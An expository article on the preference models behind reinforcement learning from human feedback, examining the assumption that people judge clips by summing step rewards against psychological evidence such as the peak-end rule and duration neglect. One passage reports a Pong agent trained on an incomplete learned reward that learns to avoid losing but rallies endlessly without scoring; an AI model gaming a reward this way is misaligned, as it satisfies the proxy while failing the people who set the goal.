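# Psychological validity and mathematical convenience in models of human preference for reinforcement learning from human feedback

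## From a human comparison to a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number, and in the textbook setting an engineer writes the rule that produces it in advance, such as a point for every enemy ship the agent shoots in a video game. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could define one with a formula over joint angles. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the rule from people's reactions to what the agent does. In its most common form, preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one.

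A comparison gives very little information and covers each stretch of behaviour as a whole, but training an agent requires a numerical reward for every moment. To infer these rewards from comparisons, researchers have to assume something about how people choose. Most assume that people score each moment separately, add up the scores, and tend to choose the higher total. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this as the standard framework. Because this assumption is about human judgement, evidence on how people make judgements is relevant to it.

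### Some vocabulary

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use for testing. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, roughly the positions and speeds of its parts. The agent picks an *action*, here a set of torques for the joints, and the simulator computes the robot's next state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that run. A *segment*, or clip, is a continuous stretch of a trajectory.

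A *reward function* gives a number to each single step, normally on the basis of the current state and action alone. The same state and action should always earn the same number. (People are less steady than that. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that human preferences drift with experience.) The *return* of a trajectory is the total of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

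$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h} R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H$ is its number of steps, and $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. Rewards at every step count in full when $\gamma = 1$, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its value. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The *partial return* of a segment is the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

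*State value* is the return the agent can expect from a given state onward. A Hopper that has tipped too far to recover is in a low-value state, even if it has not yet hit the ground and every reward so far has been fine.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that much later work follows. As the agent acts, a program cuts pairs of clips from its trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows each pair to a person. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell, in which case the program discards the pair. The program then fits a neural network reward function to all the answers collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize this learned reward. The program cuts new clips from the updated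 policy's behaviour, and the process repeats.

Learning a reward function saves human labour. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and no one can score all of it. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for agents using a learned reward to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught the simulated Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently.

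People also have to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward function sometimes captured only part of what mattered in Pong. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and rallied endlessly.

Their written instructions told raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to decide only on events they had witnessed in it. This amounts to asking them to judge by something like partial return, which people may or may not be able to do.

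For chatbots the loop is similar, but people compare text instead of clips. A person chooses between two answers to the same prompt. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes a reward model that produces a single number for each piece of text. With one score for the whole answer, there are no step scores to add up, so the adding-up assumption matters most where the reward function scores each of many steps, as in robotics and games. The scores still have to be linked to a choice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this link with the binary logit, a standard statistical model of choice between two options.

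### Fitness and reward

Someone writing a reward function usually starts by judging whether the agent's whole performance was good. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish a function that scores the whole performance from a reward function. They call the first a *fitness* function. It maps the agent's entire history of interaction with its environment to one number, and it may take any form. A reward function is a local substitute that translates the long-term goal of high fitness into an immediate incentive for the agent's next action.

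The two can differ a good deal. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lives in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on learning agents, and every one that beat the best function based on hunger alone included a penalty for being thirsty. Fitness was sensitive to the size of this penalty. It peaked at a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and some functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

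Fitness in this example is a running total. The best reward function still differed from fitness, because the agent was a limited learner that needed a hint about water. A mismatch between reward and fitness can therefore come from the way the agent learns, and does not show that fitness fails to add up over time.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, apply this distinction to human feedback. They define fitness as the overall quality that a human observer assigns to a trajectory or segment. They assume that the observer cannot write down the fitness function or even score a single trajectory, and can only say which of two is fitter. The learned reward function is a proxy for fitness built from those answers. An agent can fail to satisfy the observer because it collects too little of the learned reward,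 which is a problem for the training algorithm. It can also fail because the learned reward tracks the observer's fitness function badly, which a better training algorithm cannot fix.

### The gap in the loss function

Fitting a reward function means searching for the one that best accounts for the answers people gave, and a *loss function* measures how badly a candidate does. Write $\hat r$ for the candidate, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the two clips, and $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ for the probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$ if $\hat r$ is right. The label consists of two weights: $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose $\sigma_1$, the reverse if they chose $\sigma_2$, and a half each for a tie. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

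$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r) \,\big]$$

The loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that $\hat r$ implied for the answer the person gave. Each term is almost zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as it approaches 0.

The reward function $\hat r$ assigns numbers to steps, while $P$ concerns whole clips, and the formula doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls the loss "under-specified" without a rule for doing this, which is known as the *preference model*.

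Suppose a candidate reward function scores the three steps of clip A at 3, 3 and 3, and those of clip B at 6, 6 and −2, and a person picked B. If people judge a clip by its total, B leads by 10 to 9. The logistic curve that most researchers use to turn a lead into a probability then gives B a 73% chance of being picked, and the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If people instead judge a clip by its worst step, A leads by 3 to −2, the same curve gives B a chance of about 0.7%, and the comparison adds 5.0. The same reward function therefore looks acceptable under the totals model, but the program would change its scores under the worst-step model, even though the person's choice is the same.

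A preference model has two parts. The *fitness decomposition* is the formula that computes the fitness of a whole clip from its parts. The *additive decomposition* is the unweighted sum of the separate step scores; another decomposition would use only the score of the worst step. The *choice rule* turns a difference in fitness into a probability of choosing one clip over the other, as the logistic curve does here. Either part can describe people accurately even if the other doesn't. Someone might add up the step scores and always pick the clip with the higher total, so the sum would be right and the curve wrong. Someone else might judge each clip by its worst step but waver between close cases as the curve predicts.

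When a preference model predicts people's choices poorly, it is hard to tell which part of the model is wrong, because the data contain only the choices. Changing the loss does not remove this problem. Bewley and Lecue replace cross-entropy with squared error and use a different choice rule, but they still need a formula for a trajectory's fitness before they can compute the error.

### Bewley and Lecue's complaint

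Bewley and Lecue use the additive formula, partial return. Knox and colleagues, writing in the same year, found that nearly all the recent work they surveyed did too. Unlike that work, Bewley and Lecue include an appendix that spells out what the formula assumes, which is that a person assesses every state-action pair independently and then performs an accurate, unweighted sum over the whole trajectory. They write that the advantage of this assumption lies in its "simplicity and mathematical convenience" rather than in "any well-evidenced psychological validity". When fitness is a sum of step rewards, improving an agent's fitness is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any existing algorithm can be applied to. The drawback is what they call "a potentially significant mis-modelling of the human judgement process", and they name a more psychologically plausible fitness decomposition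 as an important direction for future work.

Bewley and Lecue's short argument rests on findings from psychology about memory for experiences, and on the observation that people often judge by what nearly happened or what seems about to happen. Their experiments were not designed to test this argument, and the results neither support nor refute the additive assumption. They collected ratings from 62 people, each of whom compared ten pairs of videos for each of four tasks. The resulting reward functions trained good agents on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed on the other two, a maze and a driving task. Bewley and Lecue attribute the failures mainly to *causal confusion*, meaning that the reward function rewarded behaviour that merely accompanied success. In the maze, they trace this partly to their fitting method, which spread the credit for a good trajectory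 evenly over its steps.

Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips of 15 to 60 steps, which lasted a second or two. Bewley and Lecue showed whole episodes of 200 or 300 steps, on a loop. A person judging a longer stretch has more to combine, so one would expect a wrong decomposition to matter more in Bewley and Lecue's setting.

### Predicting choices and recovering wants

How much a wrong decomposition matters also depends on what the preference model is for. Researchers use it to describe how people judge, by predicting which of two clips a person will choose. They also use it to infer from those choices what the person wants the agent to do. These two uses are easy to confuse because they rely on the same equation.

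Suppose a passenger's opinion of a taxi ride depends mostly on the last minute. A good description of her judgements has to include that fact. But if a program treats the description as a statement of what she wants, it will train a driver who is careful only in the last minute, which she probably doesn't want. To give her the ride she wants, the program would need to know that her judgements give the last minute too much weight, and correct for that. Alternatively, she may really care most about arriving calm, in which case there is nothing to correct. Her comparisons alone probably can't show which is true.

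Knox and colleagues evaluate preference models in two separate ways. Their *descriptive* analysis tests how well a model matches the choices people actually make. Their *normative* analysis considers which model one would want people to follow, given how much their choices would then reveal about the underlying reward function. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, but most published work measures only one. A separate problem is that RLHF fits the reward function to comparisons but then uses it to train an agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

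*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) considers a robot that moves among people and whose actions have uncertain results. If the people comparing those results are wary of risk, but the learning program assumes that they simply weigh each outcome by its probability, the program may record their wariness as a dislike of the outcomes themselves. In a simulated navigation task, the program recovered a better reward function when its preference model allowed for uneven weighting of probabilities and for a difference between gains and losses. The work has not yet involved human subjects.

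## Fitness as a sum over time steps: what it assumes and why it is used

Under the additive decomposition, a person's overall opinion of a trajectory is the total of separate opinions about its steps. The formula starts from a *feature function* $\phi$, which describes each state-action pair with a list of numbers. For a car these might be its speed, its distance from the kerb and whether it is touching another vehicle. Adding the lists over all $H$ steps gives one list for the whole trajectory, $n(\tau)$. The weights $w$ express how much each feature matters, and fitness is the weighted total:

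$$n(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\phi(s_h,a_h), \qquad F(\tau)=w^{\top}n(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}w^{\top}\phi(s_h,a_h)$$

The last step of the derivation holds because weighting a total gives the same result as weighting each item and then adding. Each time step therefore has its own score, $w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, which is the reward.

Bewley and Lecue use an especially simple version. They divide the possible state-action pairs into regions and give each region one reward, so $n(\tau)$ counts the steps the agent spent in each region. In their maze, the benchmark reward is 1 for every step in a food region, −1 for every step in lava and 0 elsewhere. An agent that spends 60 of its 200 steps in the food and 20 in the lava has a fitness of 40. Its fitness is the same whether it crossed the lava on its way to the food or entered it at the end.

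The formula's assumptions about the person come from scoring each step separately and adding the scores. Using more complex features, or replacing $w^{\top}\phi$ with a neural network, doesn't change these assumptions.

### From drivers to spectators

Bewley and Lecue credit the popularity of the formula to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, so they had a program learn from an expert's demonstrations. They assumed that the expert was trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, with later steps discounted. The value of any policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $\mu$ is the policy's expected discounted feature totals. If the program finds a policy whose $\mu$ is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's,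 that policy's value is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every set of weights they allow, so the program does not need to discover the right weights. In one test, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, 64 feature totals were enough to determine how good a policy was.

Nobody in that work compares anything. The sum describes what a driver is trying to achieve. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of sum to describe how a spectator chooses between two clips, with a neural network $\hat r$ in place of the fixed features and no discount within the clip:

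$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The change from using the sum as a goal to using it as a description of human judgement is easy to miss because the equations look similar. A driver could be pursuing a sum of rewards while a passenger judges the ride in some other way, so evidence for the first use is not evidence for the second.

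The formula soon became standard. Two surveys from 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, reproduce it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues still call partial return the most common preference model in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), and find it appealing partly because so much research already builds on it.

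### What a person would have to be doing

For the formula to describe a person's judgement exactly, all of the following would have to be true of her:

- She judges each step alone. If a robot picks up a cup, puts it down and picks it up again, the tenth pick-up earns as much as the first.
- She gives every step equal weight, so a moment in the middle of the clip counts as much as the last one.
- She does not care about order. This follows from the two points above: if each step has a fixed score and a fixed weight, shuffling the scores leaves the total alone.
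- She adds accurately, even over the 200 or 300 steps of Bewley and Lecue's videos.
- She ignores everything outside the clip. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the simulator to any state they liked, so their paired clips generally begin from different states. One robot may start upright and the other halfway through a fall. Under the sum, neither the head start nor the crash about to follow counts for anything in itself.

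Summing also means that enough small good things can outweigh any disaster. If a collision scores −50 and each second of smooth driving scores 1, a minute of smooth driving outweighs the collision.

How strict the additive assumption is depends a good deal on what counts as a step. The lunar lander in Bewley and Lecue's experiments is a standard test problem, and at most steps its built-in reward is the change in a measure of how close to the pad, slow and upright the craft is. Adding up these changes cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final value minus the initial one. An additive reward can therefore match a person who only looks at how much better placed the craft is at the end than at the start. Scoring a change requires two successive states, so, as Bewley and Lecue note, the lander's reward depends on more than the current state and action. Knox and colleagues define reward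 functions that also take the next state as an input, which covers this case but not a judgement that depends on something twenty steps back.

### Two clips

Suppose the steps of clip A are worth 3, 3, 3 and 3 to someone, and the steps of clip B are worth 0, 0, 6 and 4. The totals are 12 and 10. With a logistic choice rule, the probability that she picks A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(12-10)}}\approx 0.88$$

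The prediction is still 0.88 if clip B's steps are played in the order 6, 4, 0, 0. Someone who judged a clip by its best moment and its ending would lean towards B in its original order.

The sum depends on clip length. If both clips ran for twice as long with the same pattern of scores, the totals would be 24 and 20, and the predicted probability of choosing A would rise to 0.98. The model therefore predicts that people choose more confidently between longer clips, even when each clip's average score is unchanged. This is a substantive claim about people, and it seems unlikely to hold for boring clips, where a viewer has probably stopped paying attention.

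### What the sum buys

The agent's goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected fitness. If fitness can be any function of the whole trajectory, reinforcement learning algorithms have no step rewards to work with. Substituting the additive formula changes that:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[F(\tau)\big]=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}w^{\top}\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big]=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}R(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

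where $R(s,a)=w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. The final expression is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective without discounting, which is why any existing algorithm can take over once the program has estimated $R$.

In practice the match is not quite exact. Bewley and Lecue trained all their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, although their model of the human judge has no discount. At the start of a 200-step episode, the last step therefore counts for only about 13% of its full weight. Discounting like this is routine in reinforcement learning, and nothing suggests that it caused their failures. Still, even if a person did judge by adding up the steps, the agents were not trained to maximise exactly that sum.

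Algorithms can exploit the sum because it splits into a first step and a remainder. Let $V_k(s)$ be the best expected total with $k$ steps left to go from state $s$. Then

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+V_{k-1}(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A program can work backwards from the end of the episode, solving a small problem at each state and reusing the answers. This is *dynamic programming*, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives it as the reason why rewards of this kind fit so many existing methods for planning and learning.

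The method relies on the remainder being independent of how the agent reached $s'$. Suppose instead that fitness is the score of the worst step. An agent that has already taken a step worth −5 loses nothing by taking one worth −4, while an agent with no bad steps so far should avoid it, even though both are in the same state. The program would have to track the worst score so far, which is only one extra number and takes little extra computation. But a fitness function that depended on the whole pattern of events could require the program to track the entire history, and with four possible moves at each of 200 steps there are about $10^{120}$ sequences of moves.

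The sum also lets one answer about a whole clip adjust the scores of its steps. If the person picks A over B in the earlier example, the slope of the cross-entropy loss raises the score of every step in A with a strength of 0.12, which is one minus the probability the model gave to her answer, and lowers the score of every step in B with the same strength. If she picks B, the directions reverse and the strength is 0.88. All steps in a clip get the same adjustment because each contributes to the total in the same way. The program learns to tell good steps from bad ones only over many comparisons, as some kinds of step appear more often in the clips people pick and others in the clips they reject.

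Bewley and Lecue estimated step rewards less directly. They first estimated a fitness for each whole trajectory, then tried using ordinary least squares regression to find the step rewards whose sums best matched those estimates. The results were brittle because a region that only one very good trajectory had entered could receive a very large reward, even if the visit lasted a single step. They instead divided each trajectory's estimated fitness equally among its steps and gave each region the average over all the steps that fell in it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) later used the same rule for simulated aircraft.

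The averaging is more stable, but its rewards no longer have to add up to the fitness they came from. For example, one trajectory might spend ten steps in region X and have a fitness of 10, while another spends five steps in X and five in Y and has a fitness of 0. The rewards that add up correctly are 1 for X and −1 for Y. Averaging gives about 0.67 for X and 0 for Y, which doesn't show that Y is bad. The two trajectories keep their ranking, but the gap between their total rewards shrinks from 10 to about 3.3. The sum defines what the rewards should add up to, but finding such rewards from a few hundred noisy answers is a separate difficulty.

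Finally, a reward function for steps can score trajectories that no person has seen. Bewley and colleagues use an agent that plans by imagining sequences of future actions and adding up the discounted learned rewards along each one. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Switching from a conventional agent to this one cut the number of training steps by multiple orders of magnitude. A person can't judge every imagined sequence. A model that scored only whole trajectories could rank them too, but summing over steps also lets people judge clips of a second or two while the program scores episodes of any length. This extrapolates from short clips to long episodes, and if people judge the two differently, comparisons of short clips will not reveal it.

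### The case for adding

So far the argument for the sum is that it makes the problem solvable. There is also a long tradition of arguing that adding is the right way to evaluate something that lasts. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, give a precise version for pleasure and pain. They start from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a moment feels to the person having it, and ask how the total utility of an episode ought to depend on its moments. They propose three axioms:

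- Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another of higher total utility raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before and after it.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions (with a technical one about continuity) hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

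$$U=\int v\big(u(t)\big)\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is the instant utility at time $t$ and $v$ is a function that never decreases and is zero at the neutral point. If instant utility is measurable on a scale where differences are meaningful, they can replace the axiom about stretches with one about equal increases, and $v$ drops out. RLHF can live with $v$, because nobody measures instant utility there and the learned reward function can absorb the transformation.

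The proof derives equal weighting by dividing an episode into equal intervals. Because the value of one interval does not depend on its neighbours, the total is a sum of one term per interval, though so far each interval could have its own scoring rule. By the axiom on neutral stretches, an interval of pleasure followed by neutral time is worth exactly as much as the pleasure alone, and so is neutral time followed by the same interval of pleasure. The scoring rule must therefore be the same for every interval, so the order of the intervals does not affect the total.

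The sum depends mainly on the axiom about replacing stretches, which Kahneman and colleagues concede fails for events. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They keep the axiom by applying it to feelings instead. A tired tennis player enjoys the walk less, and her instant utility during the walk already reflects this, so no further adjustment for the morning is needed.

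A reward function in RLHF scores states and actions, which are events, so this defence doesn't apply to it unless the state description includes whatever makes the earlier events relevant. Also, the person comparing the clips is judging a robot, not reporting how she feels from moment to moment. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where someone has already decided that experienced pleasure and pain are the right standard, and most of what people want from a robot is not a matter of pleasure or pain.

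A second argument for the sum is about goals in general and does not depend on pleasure. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what preferences must be like for this to be true. It considers preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories, starting with the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Under these axioms, any two gambles can be compared, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. If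 B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, and Bowling and colleagues point out that this utility can be written as a sum without further assumptions. If the reward for a step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility, as they did for the lunar lander. Even a utility equal to the score of the worst step can be written this way. If the steps of a clip are worth 5, 2 and 4, the worst score so far is 5, then 2, then 2, so the rewards are 5, −3 and 0. The third step is worth 4 but has a reward of 0 because the second step was worse. Writing utility as a sum therefore restricts it only if the reward for a step must depend on that step alone, which makes the reward *Markov*.

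Getting a Markov reward takes a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Write $t \cdot A$ for the history in which step $t$ happens and then history A follows. Without discounting, the axiom is

$$\tfrac12 (t\cdot A)+\tfrac12 B\ \sim\ \tfrac12 (t\cdot B)+\tfrac12 A$$

where $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". A coin toss decides between two histories, one of which will have step $t$ in front of it, and the person must not care which. With discounting, the preference between A and B may become weaker after $t$, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function $r$ gives

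$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

When $\gamma(t)=1$ throughout, applying this rule step by step gives the plain sum.

It is easy to find reasonable preferences that break the fifth axiom. Let $t$ be a guest telling a robot waiter that she is allergic to nuts, let A be the robot serving walnut cake, and let B be the robot serving fruit. Cake might be better than fruit without the warning, but fruit is much better after it. Under the axiom, the warning can weaken or eliminate the preference for cake, but can't reverse it. An engineer can repair this by including the guest's allergies in the state, so that serving her cake is a different step from serving it to someone else. But the engineer has to know in advance that allergies matter, and part of the reason for asking people to compare clips was that nobody could write such things down.

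*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that writing down a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, so anyone who does this should ask whether that is appropriate. Even the requirement that any two outcomes be comparable may be too strong for some goals.

### Why the axioms are not evidence about people

Under both theorems, a person's evaluations are equivalent to a sum if they obey the axioms. Whether anyone's evaluations do obey them is an empirical question. Kahneman and colleagues compare evaluating past episodes to grammar and deduction, which people use all the time and which have rules that people can break. The paper that derives the integral also reports experiments in which people broke the integral's rules in a predictable way.

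The theorems are still useful to psychologists because they hold in both directions, which makes each axiom a prediction that can be tested separately. For example, if people reliably prefer one order of the same step scores to another, the undiscounted sum does not describe their preferences.

RLHF uses the sum twice. The program assumes that people add up step values when it fits the reward function to their answers, and the agent then maximises the sum of the fitted rewards. The normative arguments support only the second use. Suppose our viewer picks clip B at first because the step worth 6 stuck in her mind, but agrees on reflection that A is better, because 12 is more than 10. A program that assumes she added will raise the score of every step in B, including the two that were worth nothing to her, and lower the scores of four steps she liked in A, so the agent will maximise a sum of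 wrong scores. With an accurate model of her judgement, the program could have estimated the step values better and still trained the agent on their sum.

So one can accept every argument for adding up step rewards and still want a different formula for fitting the reward function. Convenience doesn't rule this out either, because dynamic programming needs step rewards that add up during training but doesn't restrict how the program interpreted the answers it learned them from.

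### Language models

A language model's reply usually gets a single score, so the assumptions about weighting, order and accurate adding have no effect there, and only the preference model's choice rule still matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that preference models are largely the same for single-step decisions, and that one can derive the main fine-tuning method from either partial return or a rival model based on regret.

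The sum returns when a reward model scores smaller units, such as the *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Suppose tokens of a certain quality earn 0.02 each. A 300-token reply then scores 6, and a 600-token reply of the same quality scores 12. Under a logistic choice rule, readers would prefer the longer reply more than 99% of the time. Readers who want a short answer don't judge this way, so a reward model trained on their choices would have to give later tokens lower scores.

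A language model's state is naturally described as all the text so far, so a token's reward can depend on the whole history without breaking the formula. By the argument of Bowling and colleagues, any judgement of a complete reply can then be written as a sum of token rewards. This makes the additive assumption far less restrictive for text than for a robot whose state consists of positions and speeds. Including the whole history does not help with assigning credit to individual tokens, however. If a reply has a total reward of 5, all of it could belong to the final token or it could be spread evenly across the text, and comparing complete replies cannot distinguish the two.

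Conversations raise the same issue on a larger scale. A person who compares two eight-turn conversations has to weigh an early mistake against a later correction, much as a person watching a robot does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, developers did not yet widely use such multi-turn comparisons in training, and they expected their work on preference models to be especially useful for language models that make longer sequences of decisions. An agent that takes forty steps to complete a task, searching files, running programs and editing documents, makes such a sequence. If a person compares two of these runs and the training program splits her verdict into a score for each step, the program has to assume how she combined the steps. A run with thirty-nine good steps and a fortieth that deleted the wrong folder would be a good test of whether she judged it by adding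 up the value of each step.

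## How people judge a sequence as a whole

If people judge an episode by adding up its moments, extra pain at the end can only make it worse. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this on 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed by about one degree. Most students found those last 30 seconds less painful, though still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the two trials. They then told each student to expect a third trial and let him choose which of the first two to repeat.

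Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. It contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain, so someone who added up the pain accurately and always picked the smaller total would never choose it. Random error doesn't explain the result either, because under a logistic choice rule, someone who adds up the pain accurately would pick the worse option less than half the time.

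The students also adjusted a dial to report their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 over the long trial's extra half minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. Using the dial might have drawn attention to particular moments, but when Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, 24 of 37 students still chose the long trial.

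On average the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this knowledge. Their choices correlated only 0.16 with their judgements of duration, against 0.80 with their judgements of which trial had caused more discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep their hand in the water. They conclude that the students simply disliked the memory of the long trial less.

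### The peak-end rule

*Duration neglect* is the finding that the length of an episode has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. The *peak-end rule* is a proposal about what they use instead, namely the episode's most intense moment and its last one. In its simplest form the judgement is the average of the two:

$$F_{\text{PE}}=\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{peak}}+r_{\text{last}})$$

In an unpleasant episode the peak is the worst moment, and in a pleasant one it is the best. (In an episode with both good and bad moments, the rule doesn't settle which extreme counts.) Here is what it implies for clips A and B from the previous section, and for a version of clip A with a fifth step worth 1:

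| Clip | Step scores | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0, 0, 6, 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| A, extended | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 13 | 2.6 | 2 |

Clip A has the higher sum, but clip B has the higher peak-end score. With the same logistic curve as before, the peak-end score gives B an 88% chance of winning, the same chance that the sum gave A. The peak-end score also depends on the order of the steps. If B's steps run 6, 4, 0, 0, its score falls to 3, level with A's.

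The fifth step is mildly good, so it raises A's sum to 13. It lowers the peak-end score to 2 because the clip now ends on a weaker moment. It also lowers the average from 3 to 2.6, so someone who averaged the steps would prefer the clip without it too. Results like the cold-water one are therefore strong evidence against the sum, but they don't on their own favour the peak-end rule over a plain average.

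Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, describe the difference between averaging and adding in terms of weights. In an averaging model, the weights on the moments add up to one however long the episode lasts, so each new moment reduces the weight on the others. In an additive model, a new moment adds its own weight and leaves the others unchanged. The peak-end rule is an averaging model in which most moments have a weight of zero. Choosing between adding and averaging is an old problem in psychology, and both of these 1993 papers refer to Norman Anderson's work on how people combine pieces of information into one judgement.

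An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman shows how hard it is to tell the averaging models apart. They gave people lists of numbers that were supposedly another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as listening to a loud drill. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The totals (19 and 15) would rank the longer series as worse, but the peak-end scores (6 and 8) and the averages (4.75 and 5) both match people's ranking. Over the whole set of series, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgements, and duration added another 3%.

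### Film clips, hospital procedures and mental arithmetic

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested whether people judge a past experience by adding up how each moment felt. Adding can seem hard to argue against. In their example of a course of painful injections, anyone who agrees that the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure of suffering.

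In the first study, 32 students watched films without a plot, such as scenes of an amputation or of penguins diving off a glacier. Each film had a version lasting roughly half a minute and another about three times as long. The content hardly changed over the course of a film, so the longer version mostly showed more of the same. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line.

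For the pleasant films, the average overall mark was 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The individual films suggest that feelings at the peak and at the end mattered more than length. The long film of waves was less pleasant at the end than the short one, presumably because waves get dull, and its overall mark was lower (45.2 against 50.9). The long penguin film reached a higher peak than the short one, and its overall mark was higher (67.5 against 59.6). Each of these figures for single films comes from only 16 people, so they illustrate the pattern rather than establish it. Across all the films, including the aversive ones, Fredrickson and Kahneman found that duration had a small effect, which changes in momentary feeling entirely explained.

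Their second experiment is closer to RLHF, where raters know before watching a clip that they will have to compare it with another. Of 96 participants, half knew in advance that they would have to rank the films, and the other half found out only afterwards. Among the pleasant films, neither group ranked the long versions significantly higher, so knowing about the ranking in advance did not lead people to add up the pleasure over a film's length.

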